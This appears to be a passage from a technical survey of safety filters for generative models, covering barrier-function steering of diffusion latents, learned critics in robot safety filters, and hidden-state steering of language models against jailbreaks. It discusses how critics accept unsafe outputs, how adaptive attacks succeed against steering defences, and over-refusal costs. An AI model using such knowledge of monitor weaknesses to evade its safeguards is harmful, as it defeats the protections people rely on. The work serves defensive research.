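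The required window may even lie outside the decoder's range. With D(z) = z², for example, no latent can satisfy a constraint that requires an output of −1. Stable Diffusion's latents have 16,384 numbers and its images have 786,432, so the decoder can produce only a small fraction of all possible images. A 50-by-70-pixel patch has 10,500 colour values, but the latent positions directly beneath it hold only about 220 numbers, although neighbouring positions also influence the patch. Except near the patch's edges, each pixel has to be within 0.07 of the reference colour on a scale from −1 to 1. A porosity target is far easier to meet because it fixes only one number for the whole image.

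Gadginmath and colleagues don't report the final barrier values, so their test can't separate these causes. It could help to search directly, without the diffusion model, by using gradient descent on a latent to try to match its decoded image to the window. If this succeeded, the window would be within the decoder's range and the sampler's corrections would be at fault. If it failed from many starting points, the decoder's range would be the likelier explanation.

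They suggest fine-tuning the decoder to account for the constraint, or steering roughly in latent space and then correcting the pixels. The pixel correction would satisfy the constraint whichever explanation is right, because every pixel has a nearest acceptable colour. However, it might leave a visible seam, since the model could not adapt the surrounding room.

### Particles and the limits of exact sampling

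Particle methods try to correct the errors of approximate guidance. The Twisted Diffusion Sampler of Wu and colleagues runs several samples, called particles, at the same time. At each step it

1. moves every particle using the approximate guidance,
2. calculates a weight that compensates for the error in that guidance, and
3. draws the next set of particles from the current ones, choosing those with large weights more often.

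As the number of particles goes to infinity, the weighted samples converge to the exact restricted distribution, even if the guidance is inaccurate. In simulations and image tests, Wu and colleagues found that as few as two particles improved on approximate guidance alone.

This theorem gives no safety guarantee for a finite number of particles. The basic method also requires a score that is always positive, so an unsafe output keeps some weight and the sampler can still select it. Better guidance reduces the number of particles needed. Without guidance, that number grows exponentially with the divergence between the restricted and original distributions. If a fraction P of ordinary outputs is safe, this divergence is ln(1/P), so the number grows roughly as 1/P.

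*Stein Guidance without Gradients* (2026) proposes another kind of correction, which generates complete paths independently and then accepts or rejects them. The simplest version, rejection sampling, draws ordinary outputs until one meets the condition. If each output has probability P of meeting it, this takes 1/P draws on average. That is about 1.1 draws for the toy disc, but a bedroom model would almost never produce a given window in a given place by chance.

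*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can avoid this much computation in every case, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The proof uses a distribution whose samples contain a random string s and the value f(s) of a one-way function f. It is easy to generate a sample by drawing s and computing f(s), but generating one with a given value of f(s) requires finding a matching s, which means inverting f.

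Gupta and colleagues also had to show that an ordinary diffusion model could learn this distribution, so they hid each bit of f(s) in the fine detail of one coordinate. That coordinate falls on a closely spaced grid, and the bit determines whether the grid shifts by half the grid spacing. Heavy noise hides the grid, which makes denoising easy, and with light noise a network can round to the nearest grid point. Ordinary sampling is provably fast, but sampling conditioned on m measurements takes more than polynomial time. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, this conditional sampling also takes exponential time, and rejection sampling is close to the best possible method. Particle methods then need exponentially many particles in the worst case. Exact guidance can't be calculated quickly in general either, because a diffusion sampler could use it to solve the same problem.

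These hardness results concern samples that both meet the condition and follow the model's distribution. Meeting the condition alone can be easy. In the construction of Gupta and colleagues, a program could set the measured coordinates to the required values, but the rest of the sample would no longer match them. A barrier method can also satisfy its constraint quickly if it can depart from what the model would have produced. Hardness matters less when most outputs are already safe, because rejection sampling then needs few attempts.

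Some simple conditions remain tractable. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, study distributions that multiply the model's density by the exponential of a reward. They show that a sampler can efficiently handle any linear reward, and positive quadratic rewards that depend on only a few directions. But *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) reports a hardness result for negative quadratic rewards, even in a single direction. Such a reward penalises the squared distance from a target value, much as the window constraint measures colour error.

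Hardness proofs describe worst cases, so real images may be much easier. *ReGuidance* (2025) reports that guidance works remarkably well on face images, which contain a lot of redundancy, but that it isn't hard to construct natural rewards on which existing methods fail.

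## Learned critics as stand-ins for safety

A sampler can calculate every correction exactly and still produce harmful outputs if the function h it follows is wrong. For harmful images, and even for some physical accidents, h is a learned critic. Premise 1 of the argument, that the critic marks the unsafe set correctly, therefore depends on how well a neural network has learned to identify that set.

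### Failure now and failure later

A state classifier detects whether a state is already a failure, while a predictive critic estimates whether failure will follow. If a robot knocks a block hard enough, the block will fall whatever the robot does next, even though it is still upright for a moment. A classifier that detects fallen blocks would correctly report no failure at that moment, so it can't warn the robot in time to prevent the fall.

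Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train both kinds of critic for a robot that sees through cameras, and call the resulting system a Latent Safety Filter. Their state classifier ℓ gives each latent z a score. It learns from labelled images by minimising

L = average over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failure images of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)),

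where δ is a small positive margin. This is the objective Tran and colleagues use for hidden states, except for the weighting and a margin that now applies to safe examples too.

The predictive critic V needs no labels of its own. It builds on the classifier through the equation

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[V(z′)]},

where z′ is the next latent after action a and E averages over the possible next latents. If the next latent is certain, V(z) is the lowest classifier score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as it can from now on. A negative value means that the robot will fail whatever it does.

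In one experiment the latent had 544 coordinates, far too many for an exact solution. Nakamura and colleagues therefore train a neural network to satisfy a modified equation as closely as possible:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ · min{ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)]}.

Setting the discount factor γ slightly below 1 ensures that the equation has a single solution, but it also makes distant failures count for less. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 1 until an unavoidable failure n steps away and −1 from then on. The modified equation gives V = 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, V is positive when the failure is more than 68 steps away, even though nothing can prevent the failure. At 15 decisions per second, 68 steps last about four and a half seconds, which is long enough for a toppling block but may be too short for slower accidents.

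Averaging over next latents can also hide a rare failure. If an action leads to a value of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, its average value is 0.8, which looks comfortably safe. Nakamura and colleagues note that a more cautious measure, such as the worst of several sampled outcomes, could replace the average.

Other predictive critics estimate a probability of failure. Nakamura and colleagues compare their filter with one called SQRL, whose critic Q learns by minimising the average of

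½ · [Q(z, a) − (c + (1 − c) · γ · Q(z′, a′))]²,

where c is 1 if the robot violates the constraint at this step and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action it takes next. Q thus estimates the discounted risk of ever violating the constraint when the robot follows a given policy, which is a rule for choosing actions.

### From camera images to an intervention

The complete filter of Nakamura and colleagues works as follows:

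1. An encoder turns the current camera images into a latent.
2. A world model, which is a network trained on recorded robot behaviour, predicts the next latent if the robot takes its intended action.
3. V scores the predicted latent.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the robot takes the intended action. Otherwise it takes the action that a separate safety policy considers safest.

The world model also supplies the experience for training the critic V, so the robot doesn't have to cause accidents while V learns. But an error in any of these learned parts can make an unsafe action look safe.

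The first test used a simulated car with a fixed speed and a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The filter wrongly passed 0.3 percent of all states, or about 1.4 percent of the unsafe ones, and wrongly rejected 2.1 percent of all states. A comparison filter given the car's true position wrongly passed 1.1 percent of all states but rejected fewer safe ones. Nakamura and colleagues then tested the safety policy from 250 starting states where an exact controller could avoid the obstacle, and it kept the car safe in 240 cases. A filter can therefore fail even after a correct warning, because its safety policy may not work.

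In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one unsafe sequence of 28 steps, the classifier detected failure only in the last image, while V was negative from step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Didn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
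| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

With 50 runs per row, the Latent Safety Filter reduced failures from 18 to 10. It did better than SQRL at either threshold, but a fifth of its runs still ended in the accident it was supposed to prevent.

In the third test, a real robot arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recorded attempts, including only 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets, and labelled the failures by hand. A deliberately bad policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single Skittle. A good policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs, both with and without the filter.

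The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects but the world model could not predict how they would move. They say their implementation has no formal assurances, because errors in the world model, the classifier and V can combine. Even a perfect solution for V would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

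### A critic that adds up costs

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies*, use a predictive critic in training the generator. Their method, Safe Diffusion Q-learning, trains a diffusion model on recorded behaviour alone to choose a robot's actions. Its cost critic Q_c(s, a) estimates the total future cost of taking action a in state s, and learns to match the cost of the current step plus the discounted estimate for the next one. The method uses two such critics and takes the higher estimate, so that it is less likely to underestimate risk.

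The diffusion model then minimises

L = L_d − η · E[Q_r] + λ · E[max(0, Q_c − κ)].

L_d measures how poorly the model imitates the recorded actions, Q_r is a critic that estimates future reward, and κ is the cost limit. The weights η and λ set the importance of reward and safety. The last term penalises the model only for actions whose predicted cost is above κ.

Kushwaha and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, with costs scaled so that the limit was 1. The average cost was below the limit on every task, ranging from 0 to 0.45. The next most reliable method, which imitates only safe recordings, stayed below the limit on 10. These are averages, so a policy can meet the limit even if some of its runs exceed it.

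Their safety theorem bounds the true expected cost J:

J ≤ κ + ε_c + [L_d(π₀) + 2ηB_r]/λ + Δ.

Here ε_c is the critic's largest possible error over all states and actions, π₀ is a reference policy that meets the limit, and B_r is the largest possible total reward. Δ accounts for any difference between the recorded states and the robot's actual starting states. Increasing λ shrinks the third term, but changing λ cannot reduce ε_c. If the critic can underestimate a cost by 5, the bound allows the true cost to be 5 above the limit.

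The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible policy and that one of the two cost critics is conservative. Kushwaha and colleagues define a conservative critic as one that underestimates the cost by at most ε_c, so this assumption follows from the bound on the critic's error. Taking the higher of the two estimates is a sensible precaution, but both critics learn from the same recordings and may make the same mistake.

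### The false-safe set

For any critic b that accepts a state when b(z) ≥ 0, the false-safe set is

F = {z : b(z) ≥ 0 and z is unsafe}.

An invariance proof shows that the final sample satisfies b(z) ≥ 0. Every point in the false-safe set F also satisfies this condition, so even a perfect proof does not rule out any of these points. Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate can hold while the intended safety property fails.

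Suppose a critic for the toy disc has learned the right centre but a radius of 0.9 instead of 1:

b(z) = (z₁ − 2)² + z₂² − 0.81.

The critic's false-safe set is the ring between the two circles, which receives about 1.7 percent of ordinary draws. If a system discards the draws the critic rejects, 1.9 percent of its outputs are unsafe. If it instead projects each rejected draw to the nearest accepted point, 8.2 percent of its outputs are unsafe, the same as with no constraint, and the critic accepts all of them. This happens because projection moves the rejected draws to the circle of radius 0.9, which is still inside the true disc.

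Requiring a margin of b(z) ≥ 0.19 would solve the problem here by moving the rejected draws to the true rim, but only because the critic's error has a known, uniform thickness. If the critic also gave a high score to a small pocket near the centre of the disc, the margin would not exclude that pocket.

Gadginmath and colleagues encountered a more basic failure when they tried to constrain the meaning of an image. They used neural classifiers as barrier functions, along with scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text description. Several attempts failed because these critics sometimes gave high scores to unsafe samples.

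The filter then didn't intervene, because a sample with a high score has plenty of room to move. If the starting noise also gets a passing score, the only relaxation left to shrink is the small numerical margin. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute the failure to classifiers that rely on features that don't reliably match the safety boundary. Noise may also have contributed, since there is no reason to expect a critic trained on clean images to judge half-finished ones well. The team describes these experiments as preliminary and gives no failure rates.

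### Why steering can do worse than the test error

A critic's error rate on ordinary samples doesn't carry over to corrected samples, and the difference can be large. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 outputs, of which 2,000 are unsafe, and a critic passes 1 percent of unsafe outputs and 99 percent of safe ones. Discarding the rejected outputs leaves 7,920 safe and 20 unsafe, so about 0.25 percent of the remaining outputs are unsafe.

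Steering instead tries to correct the 1,980 unsafe outputs that the critic rejected. If a tenth of them land in false-safe pockets, 198 unsafe outputs join the 20 that the critic had already passed. Assuming that the safe outputs stay safe, 218 of 10,000 outputs, or about 2.2 percent, are then unsafe. The one-tenth share is only illustrative. Steering would match the unsafe rate from discarding only if no more than about five of the 1,980 landed in such pockets.

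There are two reasons to expect more than five. The smallest correction leaves samples at the critic's boundary, where its predictions are least certain. The correction also follows the critic's gradient, which points towards a higher score whether or not the sample becomes safer.

To see the effect of the gradient, suppose that a latent is safe when z₁ ≥ 0, and that 400 other coordinates have nothing to do with safety. All the coordinates are independent and normally distributed around zero, z₁ with standard deviation 1 and the others with only 0.05. The critic has learned a small, mistaken weight on each irrelevant coordinate:

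b(z) = z₁ + 0.1 · (z₂ + … + z₄₀₁).

On ordinary samples the irrelevant part is usually tiny, and the critic classifies about 97 percent of them correctly. But the squared length of its gradient is 1 + 400 × 0.01 = 5, and z₁ contributes only one fifth of that. The smallest correction that raises a score from −1 to 0 therefore adds 0.2 to z₁ and 0.02 to each irrelevant coordinate. A sample that starts at z₁ = −1 ends at −0.8, which is still unsafe, but the critic accepts it. In this example, about 96 percent of the rejected samples are still unsafe after the correction.

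Real samplers may do better, because the later steps of a diffusion model pull samples back towards the training data, which can undo changes to irrelevant coordinates. But each correction after that moves the sample along the critic's gradient again.

Research on reward guidance has found a similar problem, called reward over-optimisation. A learned reward model scores outputs, as a critic does, and a sampler that optimises its score too strongly can produce outputs that score well but are poor in other respects. Citing Kim, Kim and Park (2025), Gadginmath and colleagues describe a recurring trade-off in which strong optimisation harms image quality, while staying close to the original model leaves the reward too low. *Are we really tilting?* proved another example for simple distributions, where guidance pushes outputs too far within a cluster.

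A barrier method is less exposed to this problem than a method that keeps maximising a score, because it stops moving samples once the condition holds. However, a large margin, added to keep samples away from the critic's boundary, also moves them further along the critic's gradient, possibly into regions where the critic had little training data. The best margin depends on where the critic makes mistakes, which its average error rate doesn't measure.

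### Unfamiliar states and confident mistakes

One response is to treat unfamiliar states as unsafe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example of why this might help in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. A simulated car drives into a forbidden area that the world model never saw in training. The model predicts that the car jumps out of the area to a safe place, so the critic detects no danger. The predicted latent looks ordinary, so checking whether it resembles the training data would miss the error.

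Their filter, UNISafe, checks the transition from one latent to the next instead. It trains several networks to predict the next latent and measures how much they disagree:

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution),

where H is a measure of a distribution's spread. If all the networks predict the same distribution, u is zero, even if that distribution is wide because the outcome is truly random. UNISafe treats any transition with u above a threshold as a failure and trains V to avoid these transitions along with the known failures.

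In a car test where the training data contained no failures, V rejected 95 percent of unsafe states, while a version that judged only the predicted latent rejected 56 percent. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced V's rejection rate for unsafe states from 95 to 43 percent.

Seo and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one.

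| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Didn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, all uncertainty counted | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The variant in the last row also reacts to random outcomes, so it stops more often. UNISafe overrode about 38 percent of actions, compared with 7 percent for the ordinary Latent Safety Filter, and still failed in a fifth of attempts.

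UNISafe has a statistical guarantee that limits false alarms. Seo and colleagues set the threshold using familiar data so that the filter rarely classifies a familiar transition as unfamiliar. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the filter passes an unfamiliar, dangerous transition. They describe the guarantee as an assurance about one component of the system, and point out that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation.

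Disagreement between networks also misses any mistake they all share. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed low in that area. In their illustrated example, the car hit an obstacle under each of the earlier filters they tested.

Their own filter compares each predicted latent with the encoder's latent for the next camera image. It sets a radius based on recent errors and uses the lowest value of V within that radius of the prediction. In the slippery area, the errors grew, the radius widened and the filter steered away in time. This method needs a real observation after every action, so it suits a robot better than an image generator, which has no such observations to check its predictions against.

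Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With typical settings of 0.05 for each of its two error levels and for its adaptation rate, the error could exceed the radius in up to 20 percent of the steps in a 200-step run. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot stays safe, since V may be wrong within the radius and a single step with an error outside it may cause an accident. It also assumes that the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs. A newly slippery floor would violate this assumption unless the calibration runs included one.

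### When the latent doesn't determine safety

Training cannot correct a critic whose input lacks the necessary information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes two states that an encoder maps to the same latent, although a proposed action is safe in one and unsafe in the other. Any filter that receives only the latent and the action must produce the same output for both states, so it is wrong about one of them. Two such states can easily share a latent, because training a world model to predict its own next latent doesn't ensure that it keeps every detail that matters for safety.

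Avoiding false-safe answers then means rejecting safe actions. To measure how many, Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells and compute the overlap, which is the share of safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose one cell has 60 safe examples and no unsafe ones, a second has 30 safe and 2 unsafe, and a third has 10 safe and 40 unsafe. A filter that gives one answer per cell must reject the second and third cells to exclude every unsafe example. It therefore rejects 40 of the 100 safe examples, an overlap of 40 percent.

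They compared three designs on a visual navigation task: a classifier on top of an unchanged world model, a world model trained with safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. When all three filters were calibrated to the same bound on accepting unsafe actions, the separate encoder's filter also refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. A separate encoder can recover information that the world model discarded, but only if the camera recorded it.

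The same argument applies to harmful text and images. A list of dangerous drug interactions is useful to a pharmacist and to someone planning a poisoning, and a critic given only the list has to score both cases the same. A language model's hidden states also depend on the prompt, so a critic that uses them has access to any context in the prompt. But if both people type the same words, the hidden states are the same, and nothing in the latent space distinguishes the harmless case from the harmful one. In such cases there is no unsafe region for a critic to learn, and it can at most estimate how likely an output is to cause harm.

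Some requirements depend on a context that the user can supply. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user gives a robot an image of the situation it should avoid, which makes the unsafe set an input to the critic, and the filter adapts to that image without retraining. This works for things a user can show in a picture, but people who plan to misuse an answer won't describe their purpose honestly.

Another difficulty is that outputs can be safe separately but unsafe together. Suppose a secret code has six digits, and one answer reveals the first three while another reveals the last three. Either answer alone leaves 1,000 possible codes, but together they reveal the whole code. A filter that judges each answer separately can protect the code only by always refusing to reveal at least one half, even to people who will never ask for the other. A filter that remembers earlier answers can be less strict,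 but someone can get around it by asking for the halves from different accounts or getting one of them from another model.

### Narrow properties

Many physical requirements avoid these problems. Whether a planned path keeps ten centimetres from a wall doesn't depend on who asks for it. The formula itself serves as h, so the false-safe set is empty with respect to the written requirement. Two robots can still collide when each one's path is safe on its own, but an engineer can write a minimum distance between them as a constraint on both paths.

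Spilled sweets are an intermediate case. No formula defines a spill in terms of pixels, so the filter needs a critic, and the critic has a false-safe set (unsafe cases it classifies as safe). But people can see a spill and agree that it happened, so researchers can count the critic's mistakes and add more examples of the situations where it fails. By contrast, evidence that an answer was harmful may appear much later, somewhere the developer can't observe.

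A designer can sometimes replace a vague requirement with a narrower one that can be written as a formula. For example, a ban on pictures of a copyrighted character could become a ban on any image within a stated pixel distance of a given set of drawings. A proof could then cover every image the generator produces, but the rule would allow the character in a new pose.

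## Steering the hidden states of language models

Language models make all five premises hard to satisfy. No formula defines harmful text, so a learned critic has to mark the unsafe region (premise 1). The hidden state jumps with every token, so a theory that assumes smooth motion fits it badly (premises 2 and 3). A corrected hidden state still passes through further layers and a choice of token before it becomes text (premise 4). Users can type any prompt, including one written to defeat the method (premise 5).

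### A safe region with flat sides

The simplest boundary a critic can learn is flat. A linear constraint on a vector z has the form φ · z ≤ ξ, where φ is a direction and ξ a threshold, and the vectors that satisfy it fill one side of a plane. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, combine several such constraints in a method called SaP, short for Safety Polytope. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) restates the safe region as

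S = {z : φₖ · z ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K}.

A text counts as safe only if its vector satisfies all K constraints. The vectors that satisfy them all form a polytope, a shape with flat sides called facets.

A polytope is always convex, so it can fit the safe region poorly. In the toy plane, the safe region is everything outside the disc, and any polytope that avoids the disc must lie entirely on one side of it. The constraint z₁ ≤ 1 excludes the disc, but it also rejects safe points that make up about 8 percent of ordinary draws.

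Chen and colleagues justify the convex shape with a result about policies, the rules a model uses to choose tokens. If two policies each keep their average cost within a limit, so does any random mixture of them, which makes the set of safe policies convex. But the hidden state of a single text isn't an average over a policy, so the result doesn't show that a point midway between two safe hidden states is safe.

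In practice, the set of hidden states that SaP accepts need not be a polytope, because the constraints apply to features that a small network, the concept encoder, computes from the hidden state. The encoder applies a matrix and then the ReLU function, so a constraint that is linear in the features can have a bent boundary in the space of hidden states. For example, if a one-dimensional hidden state h has the features max(0, h) and max(0, −h), their sum is |h|. The linear constraint that this sum be at least 1 then accepts h ≤ −1 and h ≥ 1 and rejects the values in between. In one comparison on Ministral-8B, attacks succeeded 51.5 percent of the time without the encoder and 1.7 percent with it.

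SaP runs the language model up to a chosen layer and checks whether the hidden state satisfies the constraints. If the state violates any of them, SaP moves it towards the nearest state that satisfies them all, then runs the remaining layers to generate the next token. It takes only a few steps of gradient descent, so the new state may still violate a constraint. Training also differs from use, because SaP learns from the hidden state at the last token of a finished text but corrects the states of unfinished ones.

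Chen and colleagues trained SaP on the three attack methods that worked best against each model and tested it on nine. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.3 percent on Llama2-7B, from 55.8 to 3.3 percent on Ministral-8B and from 27.6 to 11.8 percent on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, barely changed. However, the steered Ministral-8B produced incoherent text under many attacks.

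An ordinary neural classifier separated safe from unsafe texts more accurately than the polytope on all three models (97.3 percent against 91.2 percent on Llama2-7B), but it gave a weaker defence when paired with the same steering procedure. As with the critics in the last section, a classifier's accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor predictor of how it performs once a program optimises against it.

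SaP has no safety theorem. Chen and colleagues say that their work lacks a rigorous theory and that existing results on learning polytopes from examples rely on strong assumptions that are hard to verify in practice.

### How BarrierSteer learns its barriers

BarrierSteer, the method of Tran and colleagues, uses curved boundaries and derives its corrections from barrier function theory. Its training data come from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours that a user might ask for. The team used 320 for training and kept 80 for testing. They ran nine attack methods against each model, used a classifier to label every response as safe or unsafe, and recorded the hidden state at layer 20 for every token. They gave each state the label of its whole response.

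This gave about 2.75 million labelled states per model. Unsafe states made up 54 percent of the total for Ministral-8B and under 4 percent for Llama2-7B. The states provide less evidence than their number suggests, because neighbouring states in a response share one label and nearly the same context.

Copying a response's label to each of its tokens can train a barrier to act as a rough predictive critic. The hidden state at a harmless opening word also reflects the user's request, so the barrier can learn that the answer will probably turn harmful. But the labels record how the unsteered model continued. Once steering changes the following tokens, the same opening may lead to a safe answer.

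The same classifier labels the training responses and scores the test responses. If it misses some kind of harm, the barriers learn to allow that harm and the tests count it as a success.

With several barriers b₁, …, b_K, the single-critic loss from the first section becomes

L = Σ over safe states of Σₖ max(0, −bₖ(h)) + λ · Σ over unsafe states of max(0, minₖ bₖ(h) + ε).

The loss requires a safe state to pass every barrier but an unsafe state to fail only one. Suppose two barriers give a state the values 2 and −1, and the margin ε is 0.5. If the state is unsafe, it adds nothing to the loss, because the second barrier already rejects it by more than the margin. If it is safe, it adds 1. The barriers can therefore specialise in different kinds of harm. Tran and colleagues use four barriers by default, each a five-layer network.

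For steering, they merge the barriers into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) · ln Σₖ exp(−κ · bₖ(h)).

B never exceeds the smallest bₖ, so if B ≥ 0, the state satisfies every barrier. A larger κ brings B closer to that smallest value. If all K barriers have the same value b, then B = b − (ln K)/κ. With four barriers and κ = 100, as in the HarmBench tests, B is only 0.014 below b.

### One correction per token

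Barrier theory needs to know how the state moves. Tran and colleagues estimate this from the last two hidden states. They treat one token as one unit of time and the difference v = hₜ − hₜ₋₁ as the velocity. If hₜ fails any barrier, the program looks for the velocity u closest to v that satisfies

∇B(hₜ) · u + αB(hₜ) ≥ 0,

where α is the steering strength. When B is negative, the condition requires it to rise at a rate of at least α|B|. If v already meets the condition, u = v. Otherwise the answer has a closed form:

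u = v + s · ∇B / ‖∇B‖², with s = −(∇B · v + αB).

The program then replaces hₜ with hₜ₋₁ + u and continues. It calculates the correction directly instead of searching for it, so each correction takes 2.4 milliseconds on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP with 100 search steps.

In the toy plane, suppose a token moves the state from the origin to (1.5, 0), inside the disc. At that point, B is −0.75 and the gradient is (−1, 0). With α = 0.01, the formula gives u = (−0.0075, 0), so the correction undoes the whole jump and the new state is (−0.0075, 0).

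Suppose the state jumps to the same unsafe point from (2, 1.2), which lies just above the disc. The velocity is (−0.5, −1.2), and ∇B · v is 0.5. Since B appears to be rising fast enough, the condition holds, and the program leaves the state inside the disc. If the state were moving smoothly, it would soon leave on the far side, but a language model uses the state at (1.5, 0) to choose its next token.

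### What the theorem covers

The theorem for BarrierSteer has two local assumptions. First, each barrier and the merged barrier must be continuously differentiable, which holds by design because the networks are smooth. Second, over the single step where steering acts, the motion of the hidden state must be locally Lipschitz (nearby states have similar velocities) and the finite difference v must describe it well. Under these assumptions, u satisfies the barrier condition. If B(h) ≥ 0, the motion locally preserves the merged condition. If B(h) < 0, the violation shrinks:

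−B(h′) ≤ e^(−α) · (−B(h)).

With α = 0.01, that is a 1 percent reduction in one step. Even with α = 1, more than a third of the violation may remain.

The toy examples show that the program moves the state differently from the way the proof assumes. In the proof, the state starts at hₜ and moves with velocity u for one unit of time, so it would end near hₜ + u. The program puts the state at hₜ₋₁ + u. In the second example, the proof's state would travel from (1.5, 0) to (1, −1.2), outside the disc, while the program's state stays inside and its violation doesn't shrink. In the first example the difference helps, because the program returns the state almost to the origin, while the proof's state would only move from (1.5, 0) to about (1.49, 0). This may be why very weak steering works so well against standard attacks. On Qwen2-1.5B, α = 0.001 cut their success rate to 0.2 percent, although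 at that setting the theorem guarantees only a tenth of a percent reduction in the violation per step.

Tran and colleagues state that BarrierSteer does not give a worst-case safety guarantee and that one correction may not bring the state into the safe set. Their theorem concerns latent states, so its value for real text depends on how well the learned barriers capture what people mean by safe.

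The safe set also constrains only one layer. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, so twelve more process the corrected state before the model picks a token. These layers also use the hidden states of earlier tokens, including the user's prompt, which the method doesn't correct. As Tran and colleagues note, later layers and decoding can still turn an apparently safe state into unsafe text. Random sampling can also pick any token, because softmax gives every token some probability. The paper's experiments avoid this by always taking the most probable token.

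### Standard and adaptive attacks

Tran and colleagues tested four models on 80 behaviours held out of training. The standard tests used the same nine attack methods as the training data. An adaptive attack, which searches for weaknesses while the defence is running, was used only for testing. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and those for BarrierSteer are averages over five runs.

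| Model | Standard: undefended | Standard: SaP | Standard: BarrierSteer | Adaptive: undefended | Adaptive: SaP | Adaptive: BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 24.8 |

BarrierSteer did very well against standard attacks, and the test used new behaviours, so it measured generalisation. SaP generalised less well. On Ministral-8B it let through 23.9 percent of attacks in this test, compared with 3.3 percent in Chen and colleagues' tests. Tran and colleagues attribute such differences to their stricter protocol, since some earlier tests included behaviours that also appeared in training.

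The results against adaptive attacks are much more uneven. Steering blocked every standard attack on Gemma-2-9B, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time, with a standard deviation of 23 points across five runs. On Llama2-7B, the adaptive attack almost never succeeded against steering. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt also worked on that model, holding the attack's success rate to 2 percent, but it caused many more refusals.

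Tran and colleagues say they used α = 0.01 for all these figures, but their detailed results show that only the Qwen2-1.5B row matches this value. The other three rows match α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73 percent of the time on Gemma-2-9B, 61 percent on Ministral-8B and 19 percent on Llama2-7B. The rate on Gemma-2-9B was slightly higher than with no defence.

Stronger steering didn't protect Gemma-2-9B from the adaptive attack either. The attack's success rate was at least 53 percent at all seven values of α, which ranged from 0.001 to 1, and it was 67 percent at α = 1. BarrierSteer acts only when a barrier detects a violation, so α makes no difference if the attack produces states that the barriers wrongly accept. It also makes no difference if later layers undo the correction. Either explanation would fit the results, and the success rates alone can't distinguish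 between them.

The comparison with SaP doesn't show how much the curved boundary contributes, because the two methods also differ in their training loss and in how they make corrections. Replacing BarrierSteer's networks with flat boundaries, with everything else unchanged, raised the share of harmful responses from 0.9 to 2.9 percent, so the curvature seems to help. Using the barriers only to decide when to steer, and then steering in one fixed direction, helped much less. On Gemma-2-9B, the two versions of this approach left standard attack success at 18.2 and 12.5 percent.

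### What stronger steering costs

On Qwen2-1.5B, a larger α protects against the adaptive attack but makes the model less useful. In the table below, over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless prompts that the model refuses, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics. All figures are percentages.

| Steering strength | Standard attacks | Adaptive attack | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
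| Undefended | 23.9 | 62.0 | 27.6 | 55.7 | 24.9 |
| α = 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| α = 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| α = 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 69.7 | 43.6 | 10.7 |
| α = 1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 | 7.3 |

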